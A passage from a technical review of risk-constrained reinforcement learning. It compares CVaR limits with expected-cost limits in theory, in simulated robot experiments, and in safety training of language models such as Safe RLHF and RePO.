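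### Tracking the risk level

In a different 2015 paper, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed adding the current value of α to the state instead. This looked attractive because α always lies between 0 and 1, so an algorithm can divide its range into a grid, and because one calculation seemed to yield the best policies for every starting α. Several later algorithms used the method, and one application was motion planning for automated vehicles.

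Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that it can fail however fine the grid is. Their counterexample needs only one decision. Half of all runs start in a state with a fixed reward of 10. In the other half, the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the lowest half of rewards:

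| | Lowest half of rewards | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 0 | 0 in every run | 0 |
| Take the gamble | −50 in two-fifths, 10 in three-fifths | −14 |

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method computes 4.

CVaR equals the mean under the worst permitted change to the probabilities. For a fixed policy, one can find that change and track how it alters α from state to state. The error arises in the search for the best policy, where the method lets the agent choose a different action for each possible change, even though a real policy has to commit to an action before the worst change for it is determined.

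Godbout and Durand (2025) found in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that a better algorithm cannot fully repair this approach. They constructed a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, as the allowance method does.

Hau and colleagues proved that tracking the risk level does work for VaR. Their result does not affect methods that track the running total. Finding the exact optimum for CVaR therefore still requires tracking the running total or using a search that takes more computation.

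### Learning the threshold, policy and multiplier together

Trying many values of η separately is slow, so Chow and colleagues adjust η while training the policy. Their algorithm repeatedly collects a batch of runs under the current policy and then updates three quantities:

1. The threshold η. If more than a share α of the runs cost at least η, the algorithm raises it. If fewer do, it lowers it. This moves η toward the policy's VaR.
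2. The policy. The algorithm makes actions from runs with high reward more likely. It makes actions from runs that cost more than η less likely, with a weight of λ(C − η)/α for each such run.
3. The Lagrange multiplier λ. The algorithm estimates CVaR as η plus the mean excess divided by α. It raises λ if the estimate is above the budget d and lowers λ if it is below.

The threshold changes fastest, so it can settle before the policy has moved far. The multiplier changes slowest, so the policy can adapt to each new penalty on cost. Chow and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

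Suppose a batch contains 100 runs of the gambling policy, with α = 0.1, d = 25 and η = 20. If one run is a disaster, only 1% of runs cost more than η, so η falls. The mean excess is 8.8, which gives a CVaR estimate of 20 + 88 = 108, so λ rises. In the policy update, the disaster has a weight of 8,800λ and every other run has a weight of zero. If the batch contains no disaster, the estimate is 20 and λ falls, although the policy is just as dangerous.

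Batches with long runs therefore give noisy updates. Chow and colleagues also propose versions that learn to estimate future costs and update the policy after every step. These versions add the remaining allowance to the state, so the policy can respond to past costs.

Lee and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind does not establish a meaningful relation between the constrained problem and the penalized problem that the algorithm solves. The local convergence result connects the two problems near the final policy, but it does not show that this policy is the best overall.

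Including the allowance removes part of this difficulty. For a fixed η, the constraint is an ordinary limit on expected cost, so if some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below that limit, searching for the best multiplier gives the correct optimal value. The algorithm must still search over η, and if it adjusts η gradually, it can stop at a value that is only locally best.

### Networks that estimate the cost distribution

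Most methods for complex tasks use a critic, a neural network that estimates the future reward or cost after each state and action. An ordinary cost critic estimates only the mean future cost. Tang and colleagues trained a critic to estimate the variance of future reward as well, because sampling enough runs to compute CVaR at every training update would be impractical. Yang and colleagues used the same approach for a separate safety cost.

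For a fixed policy, variance can be calculated step by step:

variance now = average variance after the next step + variance of the next states' means.

This version assumes no discounting and a known cost for the next step. The speeding robot from the earlier example has a 10% chance of stumbling, and a stumble raises its mean further cost from 4 to 200. The second term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 196², or about 3,457. Even if costs do not vary further in either case, the standard deviation is about 58.8.

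Yang and colleagues also tested a critic that estimates quantiles and makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It learns each quantile from a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 19 times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where only 5% of costs are higher. Averaging the quantiles over the worst share α then gives CVaR.

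An accurate critic does not remove the limits of dynamic programming. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade's theorem assumes that the algorithm knows the whole distribution exactly, and dynamic programming still fails for CVaR. Their error bound for a critic that stores N quantiles grows with the square of the number of steps. For CVaR at α = 0.1 in a speeding task with 1,000 steps, 1,000 quantiles would give a bound of 5,000, although no run can cost more than 1,000. The bound is pessimistic, but the errors measured in their small test task grew with the number of steps in the same way.

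Critic-based methods may also limit a different quantity. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if the CVaR of its future cost, at the same α, is at most d at every step. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls using one α at every stage "fixed" CVaR and notes that it is not time-consistent.

The definition can be stricter than a limit on the whole run. In the standby task, the gambling policy's CVaR is 9 before the run, which is within the budget of 25, but it rises to 90 when the robot has to act, so the definition excludes the policy.

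It can also be more lenient. Suppose half of all runs start on a road where the robot always incurs a cost of 25, and the other half start on a road where it incurs 250 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. If all the cost comes in one step, both roads have a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.1. But the worst tenth of all runs consists of the 0.5% that cost 250 and another 9.5% that cost 25, so its average cost is (0.005 × 250 + 0.095 × 25)/0.1 = 36.25. The whole set of runs therefore exceeds the budget even though each starting state meets it.

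### The formula for normal costs

If costs are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a critic that estimates these two numbers is enough to calculate CVaR:

CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At α = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.282, the curve's height there is 0.1755, and the factor is 1.755.

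Yang and colleagues give this formula in their 2022 paper. Zhang and Sjölund, however, print the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α). They follow Tang and colleagues, whose paper contains the same ratio, with a minus sign in front because it deals with rewards. The two factors differ greatly:

| Worst share α | Correct factor | Printed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.288 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.509 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.735 |
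| 5% | 2.063 | 0.766 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 0.792 |

At α = 1, CVaR should equal the mean, so the factor should be zero, but the printed factor is 0.288. It also never exceeds 0.798, however small α becomes.

The error probably comes from confusing a probability with a position on the normal curve. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is correct if z is Φ⁻¹(α), but the papers use α itself as z. With α = 0.1, the printed formula gives the average of the worst 54% of runs, because Φ(0.1) is 0.54. Even with α close to zero, it averages about the worst half.

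This error could matter in use. For normal costs with a mean and standard deviation of 10, the correct CVaR at α = 0.1 is 27.6, but the printed formula gives 17.4, so a policy with these costs would wrongly pass a budget of 25. The papers' experiments do not show whether their code had the same error. The correct and printed factors both rise as α falls, so agents would become more cautious at smaller α with or without the error.

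The correct formula can still be far off if costs are not normally distributed. For the robot that may stumble, the formula gives 24.6 + 1.755 × 58.8 = 128, but the true average of the worst tenth of runs is 201. Yang and colleagues warn that their normal critic may underestimate cost and report that the quantile critic produces more conservative behavior.

### Nested risk measures

A designer can restore a Bellman equation by applying CVaR at every step instead of once to the total:

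V(s) = (cost of the next step) + CVaR of V(s′)

where s′ is the next state and V(s) replaces the mean cost to come. This is a nested risk measure. In the standby task at α = 0.1, its value when the robot has to act is 10 for the steady policy and 90 for the gambling policy. Applying CVaR again to the 10% chance of having to act leaves both values unchanged. The robot plans to use the steady policy and has no reason to change its mind.

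The drawback is that caution compounds over the steps. Suppose a disaster costing 900 requires three events in a row, each with probability 10%. It happens in one run out of a thousand, so the CVaR of the total is 9. The nested measure treats each event as certain and gives 900, so the agent would accept a guaranteed cost of 899 to avoid this risk. With ten such events, the disaster would happen once in ten billion runs and the value would still be 900. Gagne and Dayan construct a task with the same effect, in which an agent takes a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

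The nested value also depends on when the agent learns how random events turn out. If a single random event decides whether the same one-in-a-thousand disaster happens, the nested value is only 9, even though the distribution of C is the same in both cases. It is therefore hard to tell from a budget on the nested value how much the worst runs will cost.

Choosing a larger α for each step reduces the compounding but weakens protection when the risk is concentrated in one step. For the per-step levels to multiply to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, each α would have to be about 0.9977. If a single step decides whether the gambling policy ends in disaster, that policy's nested value is then only 9.02, and it again ranks ahead of the steady policy.

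*Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) describes a recurring trade-off between criteria that are easy to optimize and criteria that match the intended preference over whole runs. Its algorithm keeps the whole-run criterion but searches with a simplified version of it. For each candidate policy, the algorithm calculates the distribution of total reward and evaluates the original criterion, up to a known rounding error. It accepts a new policy only if this value improves, and reports how far the result could still be from the best possible. The method assumes the probabilities are known, so it suits planning better than learning by trial and error.

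### Which runs the limit covers

Time inconsistency matters less if the agent never replans after training. A fixed policy with an allowance in its state carries out the original plan, and the CVaR limit holds over all runs from the start. A different plan might look better halfway through, but on this view that is not a problem, because the designer never promised a separate tail limit for the runs that reach that point.

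However, someone may care about exactly that subset. If the standby robot acts only when the road is icy, the worst tenth of runs on icy roads average 90. The 90% of runs in which the robot does nothing bring the overall figure down to 9 but don't protect the people on icy roads. An operator could make a dangerous policy meet the limit by adding enough harmless runs.

Adding harmless runs also lowers the mean, so an expected-cost budget can be exploited in the same way, although the added runs would not reverse the order of the two policies. The designer can prevent this by setting a separate CVaR limit for runs on icy roads. Only the steady policy would then meet a budget of 25.

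## What experiments with simulated robots show

An expected-cost limit allows policies with severe worst runs, but training may not produce such policies. A CVaR limit rules them out in theory, but the algorithms that enforce it rely on rough estimates of the tail. Only experiments can show how much these two caveats matter in practice, and most use simulated robots.

### A robot on a fixed course

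In 2021, Yang and colleagues trained a small simulated robot to drive to a goal on a map with hazard zones. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps. Each step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1, and the budget is 15. The goal and the hazards stay in place, but the robot starts from a random position. It earns reward for approaching the goal and loses 0.2 at every step, which encourages short routes. Yang and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds and tested it in 300 runs, 100 per seed.

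| Agent | Mean cost | Average of worst 10% | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (SAC) | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Expected-cost limit (SAC-Lagrangian) | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Expected-cost limit (CPO) | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| CVaR limit, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR limit, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR limit, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard learning algorithm, and SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier on mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian met the budget on average, but the worst tenth of its 300 runs had a mean cost of 141.8, two and a half times that of the unconstrained agent's worst tenth. These 30 runs contributed 0.1 × 141.8 = 14.2 to the overall mean of 14.3. The other 270 had a mean cost of only about 0.13, so the trained agent had become a gambling policy, with almost no cost in most runs and a very high cost in a few.

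With a CVaR limit at α = 0.1, the average of the worst tenth fell to 14.3, just within the budget. The robot still reached its goal, but by a route well away from the hazards. Its reward fell from 0.27 to −0.43, still far above the −20.10 of a robot that acts at random.

SAC-Lagrangian's bad tail is partly due to the algorithm, because a limit on expected cost does not determine how bad the tail is. CPO (constrained policy optimization) tries to enforce the same limit by a different method. Its mean cost was slightly over budget, but its worst tenth averaged 58.3, about the same as without a constraint.

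The result for the agent with α = 0.9 is also puzzling. When costs cannot be negative, the average of the worst 90% of runs is at most a ninth higher than the mean, so this limit is almost an expected-cost limit. Yet the agent had less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost and twice its reward. This may partly be because the method assumes normally distributed costs. The figures for SAC-Lagrangian imply a standard deviation of at least 42. For such a policy, the normal formula gives a CVaR of at least 22.6 at α = 0.9, while the true value is 15.9. The method therefore penalizes spread more than a true CVaR limit at the same α would. With only three seeds, chance may also explain some of the difference.

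A stricter budget on expected cost might have had the same effect as CVaR. Because costs are nonnegative, a mean of at most 1.5 guarantees that the worst tenth averages at most 15. The agent with α = 0.1 had a mean of 1.4, so an expected-cost budget of 1.5 would have allowed the same policy and given the same guarantee. Yang and colleagues did not train SAC-Lagrangian with that budget, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the risk measure from that of a stricter limit.

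### Agents that miss the mean budget too

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard expected-cost algorithms on three navigation tasks, with a new layout in every run and a cost budget of 25. They report results for nine combinations of algorithm and task, each based on one to four trained policies and 100 test runs per policy. Across these combinations, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

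These figures are weaker evidence against expected-cost limits than they appear to be. In eight of the nine combinations, the mean cost was also over the limit, at 47 to 87. The average of the worst tenth is never below the mean, so these policies would also have exceeded a tail limit of 25. Training failed to enforce the expected-cost limit, and it might have failed to enforce a different one too.

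The exception was CPO on a task in which the robot drives to a series of goals. Its cost averaged 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth, but it earned a reward of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25. In a later test on pushing a box, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, a worst-tenth average of 76 and a reward of zero. So Tetteh and Fleming found policies that were safe on average and unsafe in the tail, but these robots also did little of their task.

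*BCPPO* reports results for 175 trained policies, one for each combination of seven methods, five tasks and five seeds. Of these, 18 kept their mean cost within the budget while their tail cost exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this gap.

The cost in these experiments was designed to produce such gaps. It adds a small amount for forceful movements and an occasional spike when the robot's sensor readings become unusually large. The test was also easy to fail, because each policy had 20 test runs and the worst 5% was therefore a single run. A policy counted among the 18 if its mean cost was within budget but at least one run exceeded it. However, the 175 include policies whose mean cost was over budget, so the gap may be more common among those that met the mean budget.

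### Choosing between a short path and a long one

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues tested agents on a task much like the choice between the steady and gambling policies. In a small maze called GuardedMaze, a long path to the goal always costs 4. A short path earns more reward and normally costs 2, but it costs 20 if a guard is present. The agent cannot see in advance whether there is a guard. The budget is 5.

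If the guard is there in 10% of runs, the short path has a mean cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, slightly less than the long path's. At 15%, its mean is 4.7. An expected-cost limit allows both paths in either case, so an agent should take the short one. The short path far exceeds a CVaR limit at α = 0.05, because the worst 5% of its runs all cost 20.

McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent ten times for each guard probability:

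| Agent | Took the long path, guard in 15% of runs | Took the long path, guard in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit (SAC-Lagrangian) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CVaR limit (WCSAC) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| CVaR limit with optimistic exploration (ORAC) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

SAC-Lagrangian took the short path every time, as the theory predicts. WCSAC, the method Yang and colleagues introduced, often failed to find the long path, even though McCarthy and colleagues had placed a small bonus in a corner of the maze to draw agents toward it. An agent could also get stuck taking neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think such an agent overestimates the cost of the long path and then explores too cautiously to correct the estimate.

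The paper's own method, ORAC, trains several networks to estimate reward and cost. Where the estimates disagree, the agent assumes during training that the reward may be high and the tail cost low, so it tries actions that a cautious agent would avoid. The final policy still has to satisfy the CVaR limit. Even with a correct risk measure, the agent has to discover the steady policy, and caution during training makes that harder.

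### Navigation among many hazards

Tetteh and Fleming also tried to repair the tails they had found in navigation. They tested four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint in 38 training runs:

- In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict violations. In some of these, it pursued reward only where it expected to stay safe and otherwise tried to avoid harm.
- In four runs, the agent could see its remaining budget and received a penalty once it had overspent, as in Sauté RL.
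- In 12 runs, the Lagrange multiplier responded to the tail or spread of costs in the ten most recent runs.
- In nine runs, a critic estimated quantiles of future cost, and the agent received a penalty based on the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the reward fell toward zero, but the average cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. On a harder task with buttons to press, the reward was near zero at every setting of both kinds of constraint tested, and the average cost in the worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

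A robot that does little of its task can still spend a long time in a hazard. On a course with two hazards, another of Tetteh and Fleming's policies earned a reward of −0.4. It stayed within the budget of 25 in 94 of 100 runs, but its worst ten runs had an average cost of 116. Four of those ten were within budget, so the other six averaged at least 177.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that a penalty cannot discourage harm without also discouraging the task. But McCarthy and colleagues had more success on modified versions of the same two tasks, with a budget of 10:

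| Task and limit | Reward | Mean cost | Average of worst 50% | Average of worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, expected cost | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Goals, CVaR at α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| Goals, CVaR at α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Buttons, expected cost | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Buttons, CVaR at α = 0.5 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| Buttons, CVaR at α = 0.25 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

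The rows with a CVaR limit are for ORAC, which met three of its four limits and missed the other by 2.7. On the task with goals, the stricter CVaR limit reduced the worst-quarter average by two-thirds and the reward by only 7%. WCSAC did nearly as well, missing three of its four limits, but by no more than 1.9. The expected-cost agent again missed its mean budget on both tasks, so the benefit of changing the risk measure is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

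Several differences could explain why these agents succeeded where Tetteh and Fleming's failed. McCarthy and colleagues used runs of 400 steps, each covering more simulated time, and trained for 5 million steps, whereas Tetteh and Fleming generally trained for 1 million. Their limit also applied to the average cost of a larger share of runs, which makes the same budget easier to meet. If the worst 25% of runs meet a budget of 10 on average, the worst 10% could still average as much as 25. Tetteh and Fleming's results therefore do not prove that agents cannot earn high reward on these tasks while keeping the cost of their worst runs within budget.

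The method of estimating CVaR also mattered. McCarthy and colleagues compared two versions of WCSAC with the same limit at α = 0.5. On the button task, the worst half of runs averaged 25.8 when the agent estimated CVaR by averaging predicted quantiles, and 13.0 when it used a method based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. But the version based on the formula never found the long path in GuardedMaze, so they used the quantile version there.

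### Running with a speed limit

The results are better in tasks where a simulated robot must run without breaking a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared several methods on four such tasks, each named after the robot's body. The table gives the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, with the reward in brackets. The budget is 25.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 597 (3,255) | 0 (2,756) | 0 (2,868) |
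| Hopper | 97 (1,164) | 180 (1,016) | 1.0 (877) |
| Ant | 6.1 (2,909) | 4.5 (−683) | 0.9 (2,656) |
| Walker2d | 6.8 (1,273) | 34 (481) | 10.7 (1,617) |

OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's adaptation of ORAC, penalizes the average of the worst quarter of predicted costs and explores optimistically. Only one of its 14 trained policies exceeded the tail limit, with an average of 28.3 on Walker2d.

SAC-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost, kept the tail within budget on Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Hopper it failed, again by exceeding the mean budget, with mean costs of 308 and 70. WCSAC limits CVaR but had unsafe tails on Hopper and Walker2d, and its Ant policies had negative reward. CVaR may not be the cause, because Tetteh and Fleming gave WCSAC the same fixed penalty weight on every task instead of adjusting it to meet the budget.

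Lower mean budgets also worked in some cases. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian produced a HalfCheetah policy with a safe tail and a reward of 1,693. With a budget of 5, it did the same on Hopper, with a reward of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian, which applies a multiplier to another standard algorithm, succeeded on Hopper with a budget of 5 but never on HalfCheetah. Tetteh and Fleming tried this on only two tasks with one seed each, so their results show that lower budgets can work but not how reliably.

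OQ-SAC's much higher reward on HalfCheetah, 2,868 against 1,693, must come mainly from something other than CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming also trained a version of OQ-SAC that penalized mean cost and was otherwise the same. On HalfCheetah, its reward was 2,948 with a tail cost of zero, though after twice as much training. On Hopper, with equal training, its reward was 1,246 against OQ-SAC's 877, and its tail was just as safe.

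*BCPPO* also reports mixed results for WCSAC. On Hopper, WCSAC had a tail cost per step of 0.016 and a reward of 3,129, compared with 0.099 and 3,498 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Ant, its tail cost was eight times PPO-Lagrangian's and its reward was negative. Both studies used their own implementations and different costs, so their Hopper results may not conflict. Still, a designer cannot assume that a CVaR method that works on one task will work on another.

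### When a safe tail is possible

Tetteh and Fleming propose that an agent can control the tail without losing much reward when it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test runs on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, and half of these safe runs earned more than about 2,900. On a harder navigation task with goals, its safe runs earned almost nothing. On the task with buttons, some safe runs earned a high reward, but only 7% of runs were safe.

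Part of this explanation is true by definition. If more than 10% of runs exceed the budget, then every run in the worst 10% exceeds it, and so does their average cost. Any policy that keeps this average within budget (α = 0.1) must therefore keep at least 90% of its runs within budget. The explanation adds information only where it proposes that these runs must also earn a high reward.

Even frequent runs of this kind may not be enough. When Tetteh and Fleming reduced the navigation course to a single hazard, 90% of runs were within budget, and these earned 28.0 on average, about the same as all runs. But the worst tenth still had an average cost of 40.9, well above the limit of 25. They used the same cost penalty for every number of hazards, so a larger penalty might have been enough.

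The average of the worst tenth rose to 82 with four hazards, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. This is consistent with crowded courses being harder, but the results come from one seed, and the course with two hazards did not follow the trend. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, at least one method controlled the tail in every running task, but none did in any navigation task. The two kinds of task differ in many ways besides how often safe runs earn a high reward, so the experiments do not establish the cause.

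### A tail limit of zero

Lee and colleagues report no violations at all in four navigation tasks, averaged over the last ten test runs:

| Task | Cost without constraint | Cost with constraint | Reward without constraint | Reward with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

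The constrained robot earned more reward than the unconstrained one on the Push task but lost nearly 90% of its reward on the Button task.

This result provides little evidence about CVaR. Lee and colleagues required the worst 30% of steps to have an average cost of 0, and with a budget of zero, limiting the tail is the same as limiting the mean. The only agent they trained for comparison had no constraint. They note that other constrained methods built on the same learning algorithm, PPO, did not reach zero violations in a published benchmark. But those results come from a separate study, so it is unclear whether an expected-cost method with a budget of zero would have done as well under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues' agents also started every run from the same state, which probably made the tasks easier. Ten test runs are also too few to rule out rare disasters, because a policy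 that has a disaster in 1% of runs would complete all ten without one about 90% of the time.

### Costs that miss the rare event

A tail limit on cost may do little about the event that worries the designer. McCarthy and colleagues also trained agents to manage a building's energy use over a simulated month with occasional power cuts. The cost measures departures from the desired temperature, and the budget is 720. A cautious agent should prepare for power cuts by charging the building's battery.

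The expected-cost agent exceeded its budget, with a mean cost of 773 and an average of 861 over the worst 5% of months. WCSAC reduced that average to 700, but its reward, which penalizes the building's demand on the grid, fell from −606 to −1,418. WCSAC hardly did better during power cuts. The share of steps with an unacceptable temperature fell only from 0.73 to 0.70, and the share of energy demand left unmet rose from 0.61 to 0.66. ORAC reduced the share of steps with an unacceptable temperature to 0.65, but its share of unmet demand was also slightly higher than the expected-cost agent's. For all three agents, the average cost of the worst months was only about 12% above the mean, so a lower limit on mean cost would have limited the cost of those months almost as directly.

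He, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted both collisions and cost in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. Their simulated robot drives among eight pillars and incurs a cost of 1 for every step within half a metre of a pillar. The CVaR methods limit the average cost of the worst 10% of runs to 10.

| Method | Quantity limited | Mean cost | Runs with a collision |
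|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | mean | 1.17 | 4.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | mean | 3.52 | 36.0% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 1.79 | 12.0% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.22 | 24.0% |
| VIA (He and colleagues' method) | CVaR | 1.52 | 1.7% |

The best method limits CVaR and the worst limits the mean, but RCPO, which also limits the mean, had fewer collisions than two of the CVaR methods. RCPO's mean cost of 1.17 implies that its worst tenth of runs averaged at most 11.7, so it came close to meeting the tail limit even though it limits only the mean. A collision also ends the run, so a robot that crashes early can have a low total cost, and limiting either the mean or the CVaR of this cost does not directly limit collisions.

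Changing only α in VIA gives a cleaner comparison. Collisions fell from 12.0% with α = 0.9 to 10.0% with α = 0.5 and 1.7% with α = 0.1, and the robot also reached its goal more often. This is good evidence that focusing on the tail helped. However, VIA does not quite enforce a CVaR limit, because its Lagrange multiplier rises when the mean cost plus VaR exceeds the budget. At α = 0.1, that sum is 20 for the steady policy and 9 for the gambling policy, so with a budget of 10, the multiplier would rise for the steady policy and fall for the gambling one. The agent's training also penalizes its predicted tail cost, which may compensate for this.

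He and colleagues then ran VIA on a real wheeled robot in a matching laboratory course. The robot collided in 8.0% of 500 trials, nearly five times the rate in simulation.

### CVaR limits and tighter mean budgets

Defenders of expected-cost limits can argue that a lower budget would remove the bad tails. To test this, researchers would have to tune a mean budget and a CVaR limit until both gave the same tail, then compare the rewards. Tetteh and Fleming's lower budgets come closest to such a test. The defenders have a good case in the running tasks, because a robot can earn a high reward at almost no cost and a strict mean budget does not exclude the useful policies.

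In GuardedMaze, by contrast, every mean budget that allows the long path also allows the short one, because the long path costs 4 and the short path costs 3.8 on average when a guard appears in 10% of runs. To guarantee from the mean alone that the worst 5% of runs have an average cost of at most 5, the designer would need a budget of 0.25, which would exclude both paths. The frozen lake that Tangri and Calliess used has the same structure, with snow as the steady option and ice as the risky option with the lower mean cost. In both tasks, a tail limit can select the steady option, but tightening the mean budget cannot.

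Researchers designed both tasks to make this point, and it is unclear how many real tasks resemble them. A designer can check a task for the same structure by asking whether even the safest useful policy has an unavoidable cost. If it does, a riskier policy may have a lower mean cost, as the short path does in GuardedMaze.

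## What experiments with language models show

In the robot experiments, researchers wrote a simple rule for the cost. Nobody has such a rule for harmful text, so researchers train a chatbot's cost function on human judgments. These learned costs differ from a count of unsafe steps, which affects limits on both the mean and the tail.

### Helpfulness under a limit on mean harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on harm. People judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and their judgments of harm train a second network, the cost model. The chatbot then learns to maximize its mean reward while keeping its mean cost,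 over all prompts and answers, below a budget. Training also penalizes it for drifting far from its original behavior. The algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier for the budget according to a moving average of recent costs.

This is a CMDP in which each answer is a run and each token is a step. The whole cost, C, comes with the last token, so the algorithm can use a curved function of it, f(C), as the cost without adding a running total to the state.

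*BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a large dataset of these separate judgments. It reports that Safe RLHF shifted the cost distribution of Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, toward lower values. A limit on the mean can therefore make a chatbot much safer, but it still allows a failure that cannot occur when costs count unsafe steps.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A cost model can give an answer a negative cost. The training loss in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which follows Safe RLHF, shows why. One part of the loss pushes the cost of the more harmful answer in each pair above the cost of the other. Another part uses a label that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. For a safe answer with cost c, this part is

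ln(1 + e^c),

which keeps falling as c becomes more negative. For an unsafe answer it is ln(1 + e^(−c)), which falls as c rises. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and nothing stops the cost of a very safe answer from going far below it.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for cases where very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. In its example, a chatbot answers two prompts, at costs of −10 and 5. The mean cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. If safe answers cost −12 on average and unsafe ones 6, the same limit allows up to two-thirds of all answers to be unsafe.

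These harmful answers can be common, unlike the gambling policy's disasters. Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had a mean cost below zero, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with an expected-cost limit did not improve safety further. At the end of training runs repeated with five random seeds, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe.

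### Averaging only the positive part

Peng and colleagues replace the limit on mean cost with

E[max{0, C}] = 0.

A safe answer now counts as zero no matter how negative its cost is, so it cannot offset a harmful one. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the average is now 2.5, and the chatbot fails. Because max{0, C} is never negative, the zero budget effectively bans unsafe answers.

A limit on E[max{0, C}] is still a limit on an expected value, but the cost has been changed, as it is when designers use convex functions to express risk aversion. The change also restores a guarantee that fails when costs can be negative. The average cost of the worst share α of answers is at most E[max{0, C}]/α.

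The RePO algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe answers for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on cost rises as long as any answers are unsafe, up to a maximum set by the designer. Because of that maximum, the chatbot can in practice keep giving some unsafe answers if they earn enough reward. The penalty is risk-neutral among those answers.

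| Chatbot | Training | Mean cost | Safe, according to cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

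"None" means no safety training. GPT-4o judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the cost model's.

After Safe RLHF, the Llama chatbot's mean cost was almost 7 below the budget of zero, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe, a clear case of safety compensation. RePO made both chatbots safer, and their answers also scored higher for helpfulness with the reward model.

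The Llama comparison does not isolate the effect of the changed cost, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it did. RePO also reached a lower mean cost, and the runs used different learning rates. Safe RLHF with a budget of −12 might have closed part of the gap. The Alpaca results are more convincing evidence for the changed cost, because the two mean costs are close and RePO still reduced unsafe answers from 9.4% to 3.9%. However, that comparison used a Safe RLHF chatbot released by its developers, so its training may have differed in other ways.

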